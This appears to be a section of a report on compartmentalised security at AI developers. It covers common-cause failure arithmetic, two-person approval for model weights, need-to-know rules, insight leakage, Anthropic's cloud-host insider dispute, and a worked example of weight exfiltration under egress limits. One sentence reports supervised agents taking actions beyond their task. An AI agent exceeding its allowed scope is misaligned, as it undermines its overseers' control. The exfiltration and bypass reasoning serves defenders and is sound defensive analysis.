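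### Why an attacker does worse damage than the formula predicts

Unlike accidental pump failures, breaches are caused by attackers who look for a common cause of failure. Suppose an attacker can either break into two compartments separately or steal the login of an administrator who can open both, and each break-in and the login theft has a 1% chance of success. The separate break-ins would both succeed once in 10,000 tries, while stealing the login would succeed once in 100. A sensible attacker would steal the login, so the developer would lose both compartments as often as if *β* were 100%.

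The formula also treats failures without a common cause as independent, but an intruder in one compartment can look for passwords and network maps that lead to the next. If each compartment has a 1% chance of being breached, but breaching the first raises the chance for the second to 50%, an attacker who starts with the first will breach both 1 time in 200. That is nearly five times the formula's answer, even though the compartments share no administrator.

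Engineers can estimate *β* for pumps from decades of maintenance records. Nobody has comparable records for AI deployments, and attackers' methods change more than the causes of pump failure do. The formula also assumes that the common cause opens every compartment, but a real one may open only three out of five. The formula is still useful for comparing two designs, or for showing that a risk can't be as small as multiplying the compartments' separate probabilities implies. But it is likely to underestimate the risk when somebody is trying to break in.

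### Two-person authorisation

A company can require two people to agree before anyone accesses the model weights. In Anthropic's system, an employee who needs the weights signs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and asks a second person to approve the request immediately. The permission expires automatically, so an intruder who takes over the account after that can't use the earlier approval to access the weights.

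The beta-factor arithmetic applies to the two people. If each has a 1% chance of losing control of their account in a year, the chance that one thief gets both is 0.01% when the thefts are independent, and about 0.11% when a tenth of them have a common cause, such as malware on laptops that the same department manages.

A thief who steals the requester's account may not need the approver's, because the approver might say yes. In Yan's experiment with supervised agents, people let through about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. If an approver were equally careless, the chance that a thief would steal the requester's account and get a request approved would be 0.4%, nearly four times the risk of losing both accounts. Trained staff who see few requests should do better than Yan's volunteers, but the two-person rule still works best when requests are rare enough for someone to read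 them.

An employee who can change the program that runs on the servers could also get around the rule by making the program copy the weights, without ever asking for permission to see them. Anthropic (2026) lists two-party approval for the weights, combined with mandatory review of code changes, among plans it first described in October 2024. By May 2025, it was using Claude to help review routine changes. That saves time, but if the same model reviews every change, a trick that fools it once may work in every compartment.

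At some point, no one can be allowed to override the rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that any developer in the industry whose AI can automate AI research be able to withstand misuse by its own chief executive and most privileged engineers. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

### Separated administration and need-to-know

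Separated administration divides a job between people, unlike two-person authorisation, which puts a check on one decision. For example, the person who runs the storage for the encrypted weights shouldn't also run the key service. For real separation, the two administrators need different accounts, computers and sign-in systems, and neither should be able to reset the other's password.

Keeping compartments separate costs money and slows down repairs. Many companies keep an emergency account that can open everything if the normal system breaks, so a breach of that account would expose every compartment. Giving two people half of the password each restores some of the separation.

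Need-to-know rules limit what each employee can learn, rather than what each can change. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 include several clearance levels, role-specific permissions, and research tools that don't give direct access to the weights. In July 2026, Anthropic also restricted who gets its full risk reports, which describe the dangers of its models and the measures against them. It used to share the full text with all staff who had regular clearance, but the required minimum is now 200 employees. The others get a version with a few parts removed.

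Anthropic set a minimum of 200 readers for the full report so that they could object if the public version left out something important. Limiting it to ten readers would have made a leak less likely, but fewer people could have noticed a misleading omission.

### Ideas short enough to say aloud

People carry research knowledge in their heads when they move between compartments. In a July 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways, in nine categories, that an outsider could obtain algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. Most also threaten model weights. The six new ones are approaching former employees, drawing people out in conversation, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and tampering with training data so that a model later leaks what it has learned.

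The study draws on 20 specialists, ten of whom met at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The specialists were most worried about human sources, including employees who say too much at a conference or a party. They judged that even the weakest class of attacker could use several of the methods, such as exploiting exposed passwords or former staff, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

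Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the central principle of their defence. They want fewer devices to hold an insight and fewer people to know all of it. Their five levels of protection match the five classes of attacker in RAND's scale for weights, and each level includes everything below it:

| Level | What it adds | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Good ordinary security and need-to-know rules | Very small |
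| 3 | Formal classification of information, a programme against insider threats, divided networks, checks on suppliers | Noticeable, but possible within a recognisable company |
| 4 and 5 | Isolated and shielded buildings, government-standard vetting, separated suppliers, limits on remote work, travel and conversation | Likely to change how the whole organisation works |

The higher levels are more burdensome for insights than for weights. A company can lock weights in one place and let researchers work as usual, but to protect what the researchers know, it has to restrict the researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that some measures at levels 4 and 5 would need a government's help and years of preparation. They don't say which insights deserve this. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks thieves are mainly after the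 weights.

#### Why half an idea is hard to keep

If ten teams each know one part of a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, a spy in one team learns a tenth of it. A tuning trick that takes three sentences to explain can't be usefully divided this way, because someone who hears two of the sentences may well guess the third.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models but is compact enough to leak through an overheard call. Sometimes outsiders can learn enough from a product release alone. When a company released the first reasoning models, rivals could see that the approach worked and start looking for the details.

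Compartments therefore protect a short idea mainly by reducing the number of people who know it. If each person has an independent 1% chance of leaking the idea in a year, it has a 63% chance of leaking that year if 100 people know it and about a 10% chance if ten do. Any leak releases the whole idea. A laboratory with 20 such ideas can still limit how much one leak releases by giving each idea to a different team, so that one indiscreet researcher leaks only one of them.

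Research depends on combining ideas, which compartments make harder. A team with a better way to clean data can't suggest it to the team whose model would benefit. The engineers who build the final system still need to know most of what goes into it, so a breach through one of them could expose several compartments. A company might do better to accept that its ideas will leak after a year or two and focus on protecting the few that would help someone build something dangerous or that rivals are unlikely to find soon.

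### Whether a cloud host's staff count as insiders

Anthropic's models run on machines owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In November 2025, as Microsoft joined the other two, a critic publicly argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security commitment because of these companies.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets out the safeguards the company applies to dangerous models. For models at a level called ASL-3, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights. Its list of attackers included corporate espionage teams and its own employees, but not "sophisticated" insiders, defined in a footnote as those who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights".

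The critic argued that the weights run in many ordinary data centres, and that a senior executive at a host could give a team unlimited physical access to some of the machines. A competent team could then probably extract the weights. Hosts that build their own models have a motive to do this, so the critic counted them among the corporate spies Anthropic had promised to withstand. The critic thought an attempt unlikely, with about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider one worth the risk in the following year, and mainly objected that Anthropic's commitment should hold as written.

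An Anthropic security official replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including cloud hosts. Another employee said the threat was outside the policy's scope, because "insider" normally covers anyone with authorised access, whether or not they work for the company. This employee also found it hard to believe that a host would steal from its own customer.

The second answer raises a problem because the footnote can be read in two ways. If it covers everyone at a host who can get at the machines, Anthropic had made no promise about a large group of outsiders, perhaps thousands by the critic's estimate. If it covers only those with permission to handle the weights, the group is small, but the host's other staff and most of its executives are still among the attackers Anthropic said it could withstand. The employee had meant the narrower group and could not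 explain why the footnote referred to systems.

Other passages in Anthropic's documents support the critic's view that "insider" meant Anthropic's own people. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic treated attacks on cloud providers as a supply-chain problem and set separate duties for companies that host its models, including protection against their own insiders. When it justified the exclusion in the policy's list of changes, it referred to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft".

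Whether Anthropic broke the commitment depends on how hard it would be for a host's staff to get the weights out, which outsiders can't check. Another participant in the argument pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that no staff member can log in to customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. The critic replied that such designs stop people with passwords but not people who can physically open the machine. That seems right, since makers of commercial enclaves don't claim to resist physical attacks either. But nobody in the argument showed that the weights could be stolen this way from the machines that run Claude.

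Anthropic removed the disputed passage when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, doesn't mention cloud hosts. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but doesn't list the attackers they must withstand. In its recommendations for the industry, it suggests that companies under a credible shared safety regime needn't treat one another as threats to their weights. No such regime covers the three hosts today, so it remains open whether Anthropic should treat them as threats, and it is now harder to argue that any particular answer would break a promise.

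The policy's name for these people doesn't affect a developer's estimate of *R(c)*. Each host runs the complete model, so compromising any one of them could release everything. Using three hosts makes the service more reliable but also gives a thief three complete copies to target.

### One deployment, six breaches

The following example, with illustrative numbers, shows how much of the separation between compartments one shared administrator can undo. A company offers a general model to the public, and a removable module adds advanced cybersecurity skills. Four agents handle the company's mail, calendar, code and payments. Public users get the general model with the usual filters, professional users get it with fewer filters, and users in the restricted tier can also query the module.

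Suppose everything an attacker could gain is worth 100 points in total. A copy of the general model is worth 30, and the module adds 50 for an attacker who already has the general model. Each agent's tools are worth 5. A stolen restricted account is worth 10 until the company closes it, a stolen professional account is worth 3, and a public account is worth nothing because anyone can sign up for one.

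In the unified design, one set of servers holds the general model, the module and the agents' credentials. All four agents share one broad credential, and one administrator runs everything.

In the divided design, the public servers hold only the general model. A guarded site holds the module and its own copy of the general model, because the module can't work without it. The agents run on a third system, each with a credential limited to its task. Each part has its own administrator and sign-in system, and no administrator can access weights or agents' credentials without a second person's approval.

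| What the attacker takes over | Unified design | Divided design |
|---|---|---|
| A professional user's account | General model with fewer filters: 3 | The same: 3 |
| A restricted user's account | Queries to the module: 10 | The same: 10 |
| The mail agent | All four agents' tools: 20 | The mail tools: 5 |
| A server that runs the general model | Everything: 100 | The general model: 30 |
| A server that runs the module | Everything: 100 | The general model and the module: 80 |
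| An administrator's account | Everything: 100 | Nothing without a second approval: 0 |

If the company sets its limit *L* at 35 points, three of the six breaches exceed it in the unified design and only one does in the divided design. Dividing the servers doesn't change how much capability a stolen user account releases, because a restricted user must be able to query the module wherever it runs.

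The remaining problem is the guarded site. Since it serves few people, the company can cap its outgoing data at a low rate, say 10 kilobytes a second. If the general model is one terabyte, copying it out would take more than three years, or 116 days if the thief compresses it tenfold. An intruder caught within three months would not have a complete copy, but could have queried the module without filters, which might be worth 20 points. All six breaches would then be within the limit.

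This holds only for a single breach. If the module is as small relative to the general model as in the GRAM experiments, it takes up about 60 gigabytes, which a thief could compress and get past the same limit in a week. Someone who had already stolen the general model from the public servers would need only the module.

#### Adding one shared administrator

Now suppose the company wants to stop waking three people whenever something breaks at night. It appoints one administrator who can sign in to every server and manage accounts in all three sign-in systems. Nothing else changes, and a network diagram would still show three separate parts.

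The first three breaches release as much as before, because none of them reaches a machine where the administrator signs in. A stolen professional account gives 3 points, a stolen restricted account gives 10, and the hijacked mail agent gives 5.

The other three breaches now release everything. An intruder who controls a public server can wait for the administrator to sign in, then take over the session, which also opens the guarded site and the agents' system. That raises the public server breach from 30 points to 100. An intruder at the guarded site can do the same in the other direction, so that breach goes from 80 to 100, or from 20 to 100 if the egress limit was in place. A breach of the administrator's own account goes from 0 to 100. Requiring a second approval doesn't help, because someone who manages accounts can create one user to make the request and another to approve it.

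The egress limits may still hold if they are built into hardware that the administrator can't change, but they no longer provide much protection. The thief can take the general model from the public servers, where the limit has to be looser, and only the 60-gigabyte module from the guarded site. Even with compression, extracting the module takes about a week.

The appointment changes the odds of a total loss even more than it changes the points. Suppose each part of the divided deployment has an independent 1% chance of being breached in a year. Before the appointment, an attacker who wanted all 100 points had to breach both the guarded site and the agents' system, and the chance of both breaches in a year was 0.01%. Afterwards, breaching any one of a public server, the guarded site or the new administrator's account is enough, and the chance of at least one of these breaches in a year is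 about 3%, roughly 300 times as high.

The company could have solved its night-time problem more safely by letting one person on call shut down every compartment without being able to open any. Someone on call usually needs to stop an attack, not to read the weights. A thief who stole that person's account could interrupt the service but would gain no capability.
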